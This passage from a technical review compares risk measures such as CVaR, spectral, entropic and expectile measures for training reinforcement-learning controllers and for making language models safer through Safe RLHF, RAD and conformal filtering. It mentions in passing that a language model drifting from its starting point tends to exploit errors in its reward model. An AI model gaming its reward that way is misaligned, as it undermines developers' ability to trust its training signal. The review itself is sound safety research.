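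Small changes in wording also matter. A paraphrase of that same request had an estimated probability of 0.15%. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated probabilities for 7,725 paraphrases and used 30% of them to predict the highest probability among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the split was random, so both parts probably contained versions of the same request. Predicting the response to entirely new requests would be harder.

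The method also needs access to the model's weights and an automated judge that can recognise harm. It can find harms that don't appear in ordinary samples because a language model assigns a computable probability to every possible answer. Calculating the probabilities of outcomes for a robot in traffic would also require someone to build a probabilistic model of its surroundings.

These estimates measure how often harm occurs, not how severe it is. The judge scores each answer to the harmful requests from 0 to 1, and Angell and colleagues count answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. Such a count would give controllers A and D the same harm rate, 1%, and make C look a hundred times safer than A.

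In principle, the weighted average can include severity. Using the size of the loss instead of the yes-or-no judgement would estimate the mean, and using exp(θX) would lead to the entropic score. The best version to sample from would then favour the most severe answers as well as the harmful ones. For the entropic measure, it would generate answers from the altered distribution that attains the maximum in the worst-average formula. An evaluator would still need a severity scale that a judge can apply consistently to answers far worse than most it has seen.

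## How are sequential controllers trained on these measures, and with what results?

Reinforcement learning can train a sequential controller, which makes many decisions in a run, to minimise a risk measure of the run's total loss. Moghimi and Ku (2025) did this for spectral measures in *Beyond CVaR*. In their tests and a follow-up, controllers trained this way usually did better in their worst 10% or 20% of runs than controllers trained to minimise average loss. These shares are far larger than the 1% of runs in which controllers A and D fail, so the tests provide little evidence about rare catastrophes.

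### Scoring the whole run or every step

A Markov decision process describes a task as a series of steps. At each step the controller observes a state, such as a robot's position and battery level, and chooses an action. The loss at that step and the next state depend only on the current state, the action and chance. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning improves it by trial and error. Many methods discount later losses by multiplying the loss at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

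A static risk measure scores the distribution of the total loss over the whole run. A dynamic measure, also called nested, starts at the last step and works backwards, replacing everything still to come with a score:

ρ(X₀ + ρ(X₁ + ρ(X₂ + …))),

where X₀, X₁ and X₂ are the losses at successive steps, and each inner score depends on the state the controller has reached.

Suppose C loses 10,000 only if two independent faults occur one after the other, each with probability 1%. The chance of failure is still 0.01%, so every static score stays the same. Nested CVaR at 1% first scores the situation after one fault. The remaining fault has a 1% chance, so the score there is 10,000. At the start of the run, there is a 1% chance of reaching that situation, so the nested score is also 10,000.

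| Measure | C, static | C, nested over two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR at 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Expectile, β = 100 | 99 | 2,525 |
| EVaR at 1% | 5,741 | 10,000 |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 9,079 | 9,079 |

Su, Grand-Clément and Petrik (2024) object in *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* that nested measures are hard to interpret because their value depends on the order in which rewards arrive. An engineer who models one fault as two successive faults can multiply the nested CVaR by a hundred without changing the distribution of harm.

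Many reinforcement learning methods take a shortcut and reapply a static measure at every step. The controller picks the action whose remaining loss has, for example, the lowest CVaR at 20%. Moghimi and Ku call this an iterative risk measure. They cite a 2022 result by Lim and Malik that the resulting policy need not be optimal for either the static or the dynamic measure.

### Why a CVaR policy needs a memory

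A policy that minimises static CVaR may have to take into account how much the controller has already lost. For example, a robot makes a delivery in two legs. On the first leg, it has a 5% chance of damage that counts as a loss of 100 but doesn't affect how it drives. On the second leg, it chooses between a detour with a certain loss of 40 and a shortcut with a 10% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise none.

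| Choice on the second leg | CVaR at 10% | CVaR at 0.5% | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | 90 | 140 | 115 |
| Always shortcut | 105 | 200 | 152.5 |
| Detour unless damaged | 75 | 200 | 137.5 |
| Detour only if damaged | 120 | 140 | 130 |

CVaR at 10% is lowest if the robot takes the detour when it is undamaged and the shortcut when it is damaged. Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula explains this. The best reserve for this policy is 40. An undamaged robot has the whole reserve left, which exactly covers the detour, whereas the shortcut would exceed it by 6 on average. A damaged robot has already exceeded the reserve by 60, so every further unit of loss counts equally and only the average further loss matters. That average is 10 for the shortcut and 40 for the detour.

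After a bad start, the CVaR policy therefore becomes risk-neutral. If the shortcut instead caused a loss of 100,000 with probability one in 10,000, its average loss would still be 10, and the damaged robot would still take it because CVaR weights the worst outcomes equally. The average of the two CVaRs is a spectral measure that puts extra weight on the worst 0.5% of outcomes, and it ranks the detour as better in both cases.

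Moghimi and Ku give a formula for how the tail fraction changes during a run. For the robot, it rises from 10% to 100% after damage and falls to about 5.3% after a first leg without damage. In one of their trading simulations, a policy trained on the worst 50% of outcomes was effectively minimising CVaR over the worst 17% after an early gain and the worst 36% after a later loss. They use the formula only to explain a finished policy, because research has shown that training with such a decomposition is unreliable.

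The usual remedy is to add the accumulated loss to the state. For CVaR, it is enough to add one number, the remaining reserve.

### From one hinge to a severity function

The reserve formula charges nothing extra for losses up to the reserve and 1/α for each unit above it, so its graph has one hinge. A spectral measure is a mixture of CVaRs, and the corresponding mixture of reserve formulas has a hinge for every tail fraction. This gives a severity function h:

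h(x) = weighted average over α of { VaR_α + (1/α) · max(x − VaR_α, 0) },

with the same weights as the mixture of CVaRs.

The average of h(X) equals the spectral score when the VaRs come from the loss distribution itself, and it cannot be lower than that score when they come from a different distribution. Minimising this average over both the policy and h therefore finds the policy with the lowest spectral score.

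For the robot that always takes the detour, VaR is 40 at 10% and 140 at 0.5%. With equal weights on the two CVaRs, the severity function is

h(x) = 90 + 5 · max(x − 40, 0) + 100 · max(x − 140, 0).

Its slope is 0 up to a loss of 40, 5 between 40 and 140, and 105 beyond 140. These slopes are the heights of the spectrum at the corresponding quantiles. The robot's total loss is 140 in 5% of runs and 40 in the rest, so the average severity is 90 + 5 × 5 = 115, as in the table.

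With h fixed, the controller minimises an ordinary average, but it still has to remember its accumulated loss. For a damaged robot, the detour has a severity of 590 and the shortcut an average severity of 1,040, mainly because a total loss of 200 is far beyond the second hinge.

This representation requires a bounded spectrum, so the measures it covers exactly are those whose scores level off as harms become rarer while their mean stays the same.

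### The alternating algorithm

Moghimi and Ku's algorithm, QR-SRM, uses distributional reinforcement learning, in which a neural network predicts the whole distribution of future losses instead of just the average. It represents the distribution by a fixed number of quantiles. Stated for losses, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It takes the current estimate of the total-loss distribution from the starting state and computes h from its quantiles.
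2. It holds h fixed and improves the policy. At each step, the controller combines its accumulated loss with the predicted future loss of each action, and picks the action with the lowest average severity. The network meanwhile learns to predict the quantiles that result.
3. It reads the new total-loss distribution from the network and returns to the first step.

The network's inputs are the state, the accumulated loss and the discount factor so far. Earlier methods for spectral measures searched for h by general-purpose optimisation or gradient steps, both of which are slower than computing it directly.

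Moghimi and Ku prove that the second step converges to the best policy for the current h. Their bound on the remaining error is proportional to the spectrum's maximum value and is multiplied by γ at each iteration. At γ = 0.99, making that maximum a hundred times as large adds about 460 iterations to reach the same bound.

For the whole procedure, they prove only that the average severity never gets worse from one round to the next and is never below the policy's true score. The procedure can stop at a policy that isn't the best. Suppose the robot's first leg causes damage in half of all runs instead of 5%. Always taking the detour has a 10% CVaR of 140, and taking the shortcut when damaged has one of 150. If the algorithm starts from the shortcut policy, it computes a reserve of 100. A damaged robot has then used up its reserve exactly, so the shortcut again looks better, and the algorithm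 returns the policy it started with.

An earlier method avoids this problem for CVaR alone by trying every possible starting reserve. Moghimi and Ku consider the same search impractical for spectral measures because it would have to cover every quantile that defines h.

The number of quantiles also limits which harms the controller can learn about. The default in their experiments is 50, so each quantile represents 2% of runs and the worst one is at the 99% level. Even if the network learned these quantiles perfectly, controllers B and C would both look harmless, and D's loss of 460 would be missing. Representing C's failure would take about 5,000 quantiles. The number of operations needed to choose an action grows with the square of the number of quantiles, so it would increase by a factor of about 10,000.

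### Results for QR-SRM

In the simplest test, the controller decides when to exercise an option to sell an asset. Moghimi and Ku trained one policy on the mean, one on CVaR at 60% and one on CVaR at 20%. Each performed best on the measure it was trained on, and the most cautious one exercised the option earliest.

The other two tests are a ten-step trading task, in which the price tends to return to its average, and a simulated lunar lander in wind. The lander earns about 100 to 140 points for reaching its pad and another 100 for landing safely, and loses 100 for crashing. The table gives average scores, so higher is better. QR-DQN is the standard method that QR-SRM modifies, and QR-CVaR is the earlier method for static CVaR.

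| Method and training objective | Trading, mean | Trading, worst 20% | Lander, mean | Lander, worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, mean | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| QR-SRM, mean | 1.43 | −1.36 | 27.4 | −8.1 |
| Iterative CVaR at 20% | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
| QR-CVaR at 20% | 0.64 | −0.27 | 11.9 | −19.1 |
| QR-SRM, CVaR at 20% | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| QR-SRM, half mean and half CVaR at 20% | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

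In the trading task, all three methods that target CVaR at 20% greatly reduced the worst losses but also cut average profit by more than half. The iterative method did slightly better than the static ones on the worst 20% but earned less on average. Training on the exact objective also helped only slightly. On an equal mixture of the mean and CVaR at 20%, the policy trained on that mixture scored 0.22, while a policy trained on a different mixture of CVaRs scored 0.24.

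For the lander, training on CVaR at 20% gave worse results in the worst 20% of runs than training QR-SRM on the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to "blindness to success", a known weakness of CVaR training. The controller learns only from bad runs, so it doesn't learn what a good run looks like. Adding the mean to the objective restores this information, and the policy that weighted the mean and CVaR equally had the best results of all in the worst 20% of runs.

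However, across five training runs with different random seeds, that score of −2.9 has a standard deviation of 20.6, and QR-DQN's −24.8 has a standard deviation of 23.4. With so few runs and so much variation, the order of the lander results is uncertain.

The worst-20% columns are an independent check on policies trained on the mean, but not on policies trained on CVaR at 20%, which optimize that same quantity. The tables don't separately report any tail smaller than 20%, or the lander's crash rate, so we can't tell whether the spectral policies crash less often or only lose fewer points in mediocre landings.

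### Continuous actions and fixed records

QR-SRM works only when the controller chooses from a list of actions. The follow-up, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), covers continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies. A critic network predicts the loss distribution, and an actor network learns to choose actions. The paper also covers offline learning, where the controller learns only from a fixed record of past runs.

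In the version whose actor always picks the same action in the same situation, training weights each possible outcome's influence on the actor by the spectrum's height at that outcome's rank. Under CVaR at 1%, only the worst 1% of outcomes influence the actor, whereas a mixture that includes the mean uses every outcome.

For problems with finitely many states and actions, Moghimi and Ku prove that the spectral score never gets worse during training, that it converges, and that the gradient approaches zero. A zero gradient means small changes to the policy no longer help, but a very different policy may still be better.

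The next table compares offline controllers trained on the mean with controllers trained by the same method on a mixture of the mean and CVaR. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert policy. The tail is the worst 10% of runs for HIV treatment and the worst 20% for the other tasks.

| Task | Trained on mean: mean | Trained on mean: tail | Spectral: mean | Spectral: tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
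| Portfolio, test period | 100.0 | 0.8 | 84.5 | 30.7 |
| HIV treatment | 71.8 | 37.3 | 76.0 | 43.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 52.8 | 43.2 | 52.8 | 38.6 |
| Hopper | 68.3 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 43.4 |
| Walker2D | 86.3 | 69.8 | 88.7 | 81.9 |

The portfolio controller divides money among US shares, gold and cash. It is trained on the first 80% of the period from 2005 to 2024 and tested on the rest. The HIV task simulates 1,000 days of treatment with drug effects that vary at random. The last three tasks use simulated robots with added random penalties.

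Spectral training improved the tail in three of the five tasks. For Hopper, it lowered both the mean and the tail. Moghimi and Ku suggest that estimates of the worst quantiles are noisier because they depend on fewer samples, so giving those quantiles more weight can make a policy worse. Rarer harms would make this problem worse.

The results were better when the simulated robots could learn by trial and error. In the same comparison with the trial-and-error version of the method, the worst-20% score rose from 76 to 93 for HalfCheetah, from 95 to 99 for Hopper and from 67 to 94 for Walker2D. But Hopper's best tail score, 105, came from another method trained on the mean. A widely used iterative method did worse in the tail on Hopper and Walker2D than its version trained on the mean. Moghimi and Ku attribute this to excessive caution over long runs. In the trading task, where they changed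 only the risk measure, the iterative version also had a lower average return.

The robots' hazards are frequent and moderate. HalfCheetah, for example, has a 10% chance of losing 70 points at each step on which it runs too fast. If it runs too fast for a whole 200-step episode, it receives about 20 penalties, with a standard deviation of about 4. Such totals are close to normally distributed, so it is hard to use their tails to distinguish CVaR from a measure that puts more weight on extremes.

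Only the portfolio test measured an extreme outcome separately from the objective. This was the maximum drawdown, the largest fall in the portfolio's value from an earlier peak. During the test period, it was 24.3% for the controller trained on the mean and 24.5% for the one trained purely on CVaR, although their tail scores were 0.8 and 33.2 respectively. The controller trained on 20% mean and 80% CVaR had a maximum drawdown of 15.3%. A large improvement in CVaR over three-month episodes therefore didn't guarantee a smaller worst fall over several years.

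### Entropic planning without a memory

A controller that minimises the entropic measure does not need to remember its accumulated loss. If it has already lost s, the disutility of a further loss x is exp(θ(s + x)), which equals exp(θs) times exp(θx). The factor exp(θs) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

For the robot's second leg, the entropic score of the shortcut is 15.9 at θ = 0.01 and 55.1 at θ = 0.05, while the detour always scores 40. The robot takes the shortcut when θ is below about 0.034 and the detour when θ is higher, whether or not it is damaged.

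This property permits ordinary dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its end. Let W(s) be the lowest achievable average of exp(θ × remaining loss) from state s. It satisfies

W(s) = min over actions of E[ exp(θ × loss at this step) · W(next state) ],

with W = 1 at the end of the run. The static and nested versions of the entropic measure are therefore the same, which is why C scores 9,079 in both columns of the first table. According to Su and colleagues, no other law-invariant risk measure has this property, apart from its two limiting cases, the mean and the worst case.

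Discounting makes an entropic controller less cautious about more distant harms, because multiplying a later loss by γᵗ has the same effect on rankings as multiplying θ by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, an initial θ of 0.01 falls to an effective 0.0001 after about 460 steps, which lowers C's score from 9,079 to 1.7, close to its mean. Because the effective θ changes over time, the best policy depends on the time as well as the state.

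Su and colleagues therefore drop the discount and use the total loss, for tasks that are certain to end under any policy. They prove that if the best achievable score is finite, the best policy is stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Their result allows both losses and gains in the same task, which earlier results of this kind did not.

Engineers often use discounting to represent a run that ends at random, which gives the right average but not the right entropic score. In one of Su and colleagues' examples, a process loses 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is exactly 2, so the entropic score is 2 at every θ. If the process instead continues after each step with probability 0.9, the average total is still 2, but the length of the run is uncertain. The entropic score is then about 6.1 at θ = 0.5 and infinite once θ exceeds about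 0.53. Standard algorithms, including linear programming, need only small changes to find the best policy.

### EVaR as a series of entropic problems

EVaR is the minimum over θ of the entropic score plus ln(1/α)/θ, so minimising it over policies means choosing the policy and θ together. Su and colleagues solve the entropic problem for a grid of θ values, add ln(1/α)/θ to each result and keep the policy with the lowest sum. The grid can be finite because very small values of θ give almost the same score as the mean, and the added term is negligible for very large values.

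The best EVaR policy is therefore an entropic policy for some θ, so it has no memory either. In the delivery example with damage in 5% of runs, always taking the detour has the lowest EVaR at 10%, about 128.5. The other three choices have EVaRs between 131 and 134.

Su and colleagues tested the method on a gambler who starts with 1 to 7 units and has a 68% chance of winning each bet. The gambler can stop at any time, and the game ends at 7 units or at zero, where the final score is −1. At α = 20%, the best policy is never to bet. At α = 40%, the gambler bets one unit at a time and stops if left with 1 unit. At α = 70% and α = 90%, the gambler always ends with either 7 units or nothing.

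Simulations of 7,000 games for the policies show the full distribution of final capital, so the worst outcome is visible separately from the EVaR score. Ruin never occurs under the policies for 20% and 40%. Caution lowers average final capital. A direct calculation gives an average of 4 units for never betting and about 5.4 for the 40% policy, which reaches 7 units in about 74% of games and 1 unit in the rest. The example has known probabilities and is small enough to solve exactly, so it does not test whether the method works when a controller has to learn about rare failures from experience.

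Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, use policies that are optimal for entropic risk as candidates for other objectives. They prove that only finitely many policies are optimal as θ varies, and that usually just one action in one state changes from one policy to the next. Their algorithm finds all of these policies, and a designer can then choose the one with the best CVaR or the lowest chance of exceeding a loss limit. The robot has two such policies, always taking the shortcut and always taking the detour. The detour has the lower CVaR, 90, but the policy that remembers damage achieves 75. The approximation doesn't have to keep track of damage, but it misses any improvement that doing so would bring.

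### Learning with expectiles

In *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective*, Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) train a controller to minimise the expectile of its total loss. They use a policy gradient method, in which the controller chooses actions at random and, after each batch of runs, raises the probability of actions from low-loss runs and lowers the probability of those from high-loss runs.

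Differentiating the expectile's balance condition gives each run's weight in training. Up to a common factor, a run with total loss X above the expectile e has weight β(X − e), and a run below it has the negative weight X − e. With CVaR, only the worst share of runs has any weight, so at α = 1% a batch of 1,000 runs provides about ten useful ones. The expectile uses every run, which should reduce CVaR's blindness to success.

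The weight grows only in proportion to the excess above e, so training does not push the controller to avoid a spread that lies entirely above e, such as the one separating D from A at β = 100.

Patel and colleagues also bound the error of estimating an expectile from m independent runs. For β of at least 1, the average squared error is at most β² · E[(X − e)²]/m. For controller A at β = 100, this guarantees a typical error of 1 or less only after about 25 million runs. The standard large-sample formula gives about 63,000, so the bound is very cautious here, but either number is large for a controller that must re-estimate the expectile after every policy change.

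Their worked example has up to three decisions, each between two actions with normally distributed costs. One action's cost has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other's has mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.4. With two decisions left, the steadier action becomes preferable at about τ = 0.77, or β = 3.3. For normal losses, an expectile is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, so the example shows a trade-off between average cost and variation but does not involve rare harms.

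They then test the method on simulated robots against a standard policy gradient method and against versions that use CVaR and a variance penalty. They report that the expectile controller had higher average rewards and lower variance than all of these. However, a controller with lower variance can still cause a rare disaster. Controller A has lower variance than the noisy controller but is far more likely to lose 100.

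Clavier and colleagues apply an expectile at every step instead of to the total loss. Patel and colleagues point out that the resulting policy does not necessarily minimise the expectile of the total loss. The nested (per-step) and static (total-loss) expectiles can differ greatly for rare harms. For C's two faults, the nested expectile is about 25 times the static one.

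## What happens when language models are trained or filtered with spectral measures?

In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, language models trained with spectral weights gave slightly fewer unsafe answers than a model trained to keep its average harm low. These results do not show whether catastrophic answers became rarer, because the weights barely distinguish controller A from controller C, and the main results don't measure how severe each unsafe answer is. Chen and colleagues instead filter an already trained model's answers, which can keep a spectral measure below a chosen limit with a statistical guarantee. For harms as rare as C's, that guarantee requires far more data than their experiments used.

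### A limit on average cost

Developers commonly train language models to match people's preferences using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A reward model learns from these choices to score answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because a model that drifts too far tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

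A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harm, and also marked each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model learned from the harm rankings and the safety labels. The labels trained the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it.

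Dai and colleagues first set the goal of maximizing average reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. Training subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, and the multiple rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below. Three rounds of training cut the share of harmful answers on their evaluation set from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human annotators.

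Learned costs can be negative, so a limit on the average cost allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. If a model's answers have a cost of −12 in 99% of cases and 188 in the other 1%, its average cost is −10.

### Comparing costs at every quantile

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, replace the limit on average cost with a comparison of two cost distributions. Their method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). The reference is the model before reinforcement learning, and ideally the new model would have a lower cost at every quantile, which is first-order dominance. RAD requires something weaker, a minimum weighted total of improvements:

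gain = ∫₀¹ φ(u) · max(Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u), 0) du ≥ κ,

where Q_ref and Q_new are the cost quantiles of the two models, φ is the spectrum and κ is the required improvement.

The gain leaves out every quantile at which the new model is worse. Let the reverse gap be the weighted total of those deteriorations. A spectral measure is a weighted average of quantiles, so

M_φ(reference) − M_φ(new) = gain − reverse gap.

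If no quantile gets worse, the spectral measure falls by at least κ. If some quantiles get worse, the constraint guarantees a reduction only when κ is larger than the reverse gap. Chittepu and colleagues state this condition and say the reverse gap typically approaches zero near the end of training.

Rare harms can easily violate the condition. Suppose the reference model fails like controller A, the new model fails like B, and φ is the linear spectrum over the worst 1%. B's loss is 100 lower than A's between the 99% and 99.9% quantiles and 900 higher beyond the 99.9% quantile. The gain is 81 and the reverse gap is 171, so the new model satisfies the constraint at κ = 10 even though its spectral score is 190, compared with 100 for the reference model. Reducing B's loss of 1,000 to 500 would not change the gain, because 500 is still worse than A's 100, so the constraint does not reward that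 improvement. Limiting the spectral measure would avoid the problem, because the score falls only by the gain minus the reverse gap.

The formula for updating the model has a related weakness. As printed, it gives an answer a bonus for each estimated quantile that the answer's cost does not exceed, so the bonus depends on the cost's rank, not its size. An exact derivative would also divide each quantile's term by the density of costs around that quantile, which would give more influence to the upper tail, where costs are sparse.

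### RAD's results

Chittepu and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harm. They set κ to 10. The reference model's average cost was about zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a matching average-cost limit of −10.

The table gives means and standard deviations over three random seeds. The trained cost model classified answers to BeaverTails test requests as safe or unsafe. The other columns compare each model with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a collection of adversarial requests not used in training. For each request, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged which of the two answers was less harmful.

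| Training | Safe answers | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 55% | 11.5 ± 2.5% | 20.4 ± 1.1% | 68.1 ± 2.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92 ± 5% | 38.0 ± 6.9% | 22.2 ± 15.0% | 39.8 ± 8.4% |
| RAD, CVaR at 10% | 97% | 28.6 ± 7.8% | 46.5 ± 2.1% | 24.9 ± 6.6% |
| RAD, exponential | 96 ± 1% | 28.0 ± 6.1% | 52.2 ± 7.0% | 19.9 ± 2.2% |
| RAD, power | 96 ± 1% | 30.4 ± 2.0% | 48.9 ± 1.1% | 20.7 ± 2.7% |
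| RAD, linear | 94 ± 3% | 34.2 ± 2.8% | 37.0 ± 12.8% | 28.9 ± 13.4% |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 24.7 ± 1.7% | 49.7 ± 7.4% | 25.5 ± 8.1% |

The power weights have the clearest advantage on HarmBench, with a lead of almost 10 points and small spreads. CVaR's lead is under 4 points, well within the variation between seeds. RAD also uses a different reinforcement learning algorithm from Safe RLHF, so the weights may not explain all the differences. The equal-weights version is a better control because it shares RAD's algorithm, but its share of safe answers varies too much between seeds for a firm comparison.

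The costs provide better evidence that the weights had an effect. Compared with Safe RLHF, the CVaR version had lower costs in the worst 10% of answers but a higher average cost, which is the trade-off CVaR weights should produce. Both differences were several times the spread between seeds. The CVaR version was also somewhat less helpful, since the reward model more often scored Safe RLHF's answers higher. The exponential and power versions were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

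The sizes of these cost differences can't be compared across spectra, because Chittepu and colleagues did not scale the weights to total 1. With the Wang weights, the weighted cost was 433 lower than the reference model's, while with the exponential, power, linear and CVaR weights it was 134 to 145 lower. But the area under the Wang weight as printed is about 2.85, and dividing by this gives a reduction of about 152.

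The printed weight also has the wrong shape because it uses the Wang transform itself, when a spectrum should be the transform's slope. The slope grows without limit towards the worst outcome, while the printed weight, rescaled to an area of 1, never exceeds 1.45. This error makes the only unbounded spectrum in the comparison bounded.

### Whether catastrophes became rarer

Even perfect training on these measures would do little to discourage rare catastrophes, because RAD's version of CVaR covers the worst 10% of answers and its other spectra rise only gently. The table shows scores for controllers A and C with Chittepu and colleagues' parameters.

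| Spectrum | A | C |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Linear | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| Power | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Exponential | 3.11 | 3.16 |
| Wang transform, correct slope | 5.2 | 12.7 |

Replacing A's failures with C's would change the first four scores by less than 2%. Only the Wang transform would clearly penalise the change, and the weight as printed does not implement that transform.

The share of safe answers cannot fill this gap, because counting failures makes C look safer than A. The HarmBench comparison uses harmfulness only to decide which of two answers is worse. A model that is slightly less rude than another on ten requests but gives a catastrophic answer to an eleventh therefore wins ten comparisons to one.

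### Choosing the tail fraction after training

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model on CVaR at many tail fractions and lets the user choose the fraction for each request. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, needs a separate model for each fraction. In the new method, the fraction is an input that adjusts some of the model's parameters, and a second network predicts the best reserve in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula.

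They tested the method on Pythia-70M, a very small model. With signs changed so that lower is better, the worst 20% of answers had an average cost of 2.83 before training. RA-RLHF lowered this to −5.57 when trained on the worst 90% of answers and to −8.48 when trained on the worst 10%. The adjustable model reached −8.54. The spread over five seeds was about 0.2, so the choice of tail fraction clearly mattered. However, the smallest fraction used in training was again 10%. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that learned cost models are imperfect substitutes for human judgement.

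They also compute CVaR separately for each request and then average over requests, whereas RAD pools all answers into one distribution. Suppose one answer in 10,000 causes a loss of 10,000. If every request carries this risk, CVaR at 10% is 10 for each request, and so is the average. If instead one request in 10,000 always produces the harmful answer and the others never do, CVaR is 10,000 for that request and 0 for the rest, so the average is 1. Pooling gives 10 in both cases. Averaging over requests is therefore risk-neutral about harm concentrated in a few of them. Such concentration is plausible, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request could enormously change its estimated probability of a harmful answer.

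### When costs only order harms

Cost models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which treats the difference between two costs as the log-odds that an annotator will call one answer more harmful than the other. A difference of 4.6, for example, corresponds to 99% agreement. The difference therefore measures how reliably annotators agree, which may have little to do with how much more harmful one answer is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice can both win almost every comparison, so the model treats them as equally important.

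A cost model can order every pair of harms correctly and still reverse the ranking of the controllers. Suppose it scores a loss of x as ln(1 + x), so that worse harms always get higher scores but the differences between large losses shrink. The table shows the results of applying the linear spectrum over the worst 1% to both the original losses and these scores.

| Scale | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
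| Original losses | 100 | 136 | 190 | 199 |
| Compressed costs | 4.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 0.18 |

On the compressed scale, C looks 25 times safer than A. First-order dominance, the condition that inspired RAD, avoids this problem because a model that is better at every quantile stays better under any rescaling that preserves the order of harms. The weighted gain loses this advantage because it adds up the sizes of the improvements.

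Pooling costs across requests also assumes that the costs of answers to different requests are comparable. Annotators compare answers to the same request, so adding a constant to the costs of all answers to one request would not affect how well the model predicts their choices. Safe RLHF reduces this ambiguity with safety labels, which make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), an earlier paper from the group behind RAD, leaves out the training terms that use these labels. For RAD, Chittepu and colleagues say they followed Safe RLHF's procedure, but they also say they trained the cost model with the standard Bradley–Terry method, which lacks those terms. Without the terms, the share of answers below a cost threshold has no clear interpretation.

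*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that the Bradley–Terry model has to give one answer in a pair a higher cost even when both are harmless. In one of the paper's examples, Safe RLHF's cost model rates a safe answer about a book with a jailbreak scene as unsafe.

Cost models also make errors. Dai and colleagues' cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, ordered 70% of test pairs correctly and classified 86% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. If RAD's cost model is about as accurate, differences of a few points between 93% and 97% are hard to interpret, especially since the same model supplied the training signal and scored the results.

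Better labels could help. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) provides 265,000 question-and-answer pairs labelled with three levels of severity. Minor harm is short-lived and affects individuals, while severe harm often affects whole groups and requires a national or international response. The paper's classifier correctly labelled 64% of the severe answers and wrongly labelled 2.65% of the others as severe. If the same error rate held for a model that gives one severe answer in 10,000, the classifier would raise about 265 false alarms for each severe answer.

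We still can't tell from three levels how many minor harms equal a severe one. Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected judgements on more than 25,000 pairs. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The method could provide a scale for harm, but the data come from ordinary chatbot conversations, and people may find it much harder to put a price on a catastrophe.

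### Filtering answers with a guarantee

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and reject some of its answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, show how to choose the rejection threshold so that a weighted average of loss quantiles, such as CVaR, stays below a limit. The calibration has four steps:

1. The developer collects a random sample of requests and generates several answers to each. A program scores every answer for harm, and people rate the same answers.
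2. For each possible threshold, the developer keeps the answers with machine scores below it. The request's loss is the worst human rating among those answers, or zero if none remain, because the model then declines to respond.
3. The developer computes the risk measure from these losses and adds a margin for sampling error.
4. Starting from the strictest threshold, the developer relaxes it for as long as the risk plus the margin stays within the limit.

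When the model is in use, it generates answers until one scores below the threshold.

The search in the last step works because relaxing the threshold can only add answers, so each request's loss either stays the same or rises. The true risk of the filtered model is then within the limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This guarantee doesn't require the machine scores to be accurate or calibrated, because the human ratings determine the losses. Poor machine scores only make the filter discard more acceptable answers.

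The main version of the method relies on a normal approximation, so its guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. Chen and colleagues also give two versions whose guarantees hold for any sample size. These are stricter than necessary because they protect against errors in all the quantiles at once, whatever weight each one gets.

In the experiments, Llama 2 7B generated 40 answers to each of 10,000 requests from a collection designed to provoke toxic text. The experiments used 60% of the requests to choose the threshold and the rest to test it. All three versions kept CVaR within the limit on the test requests for tail fractions of 50%, 25% and 10%. The main version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest extra answers. However, an automated toxicity classifier, Detoxify, replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it provided the machine scores.

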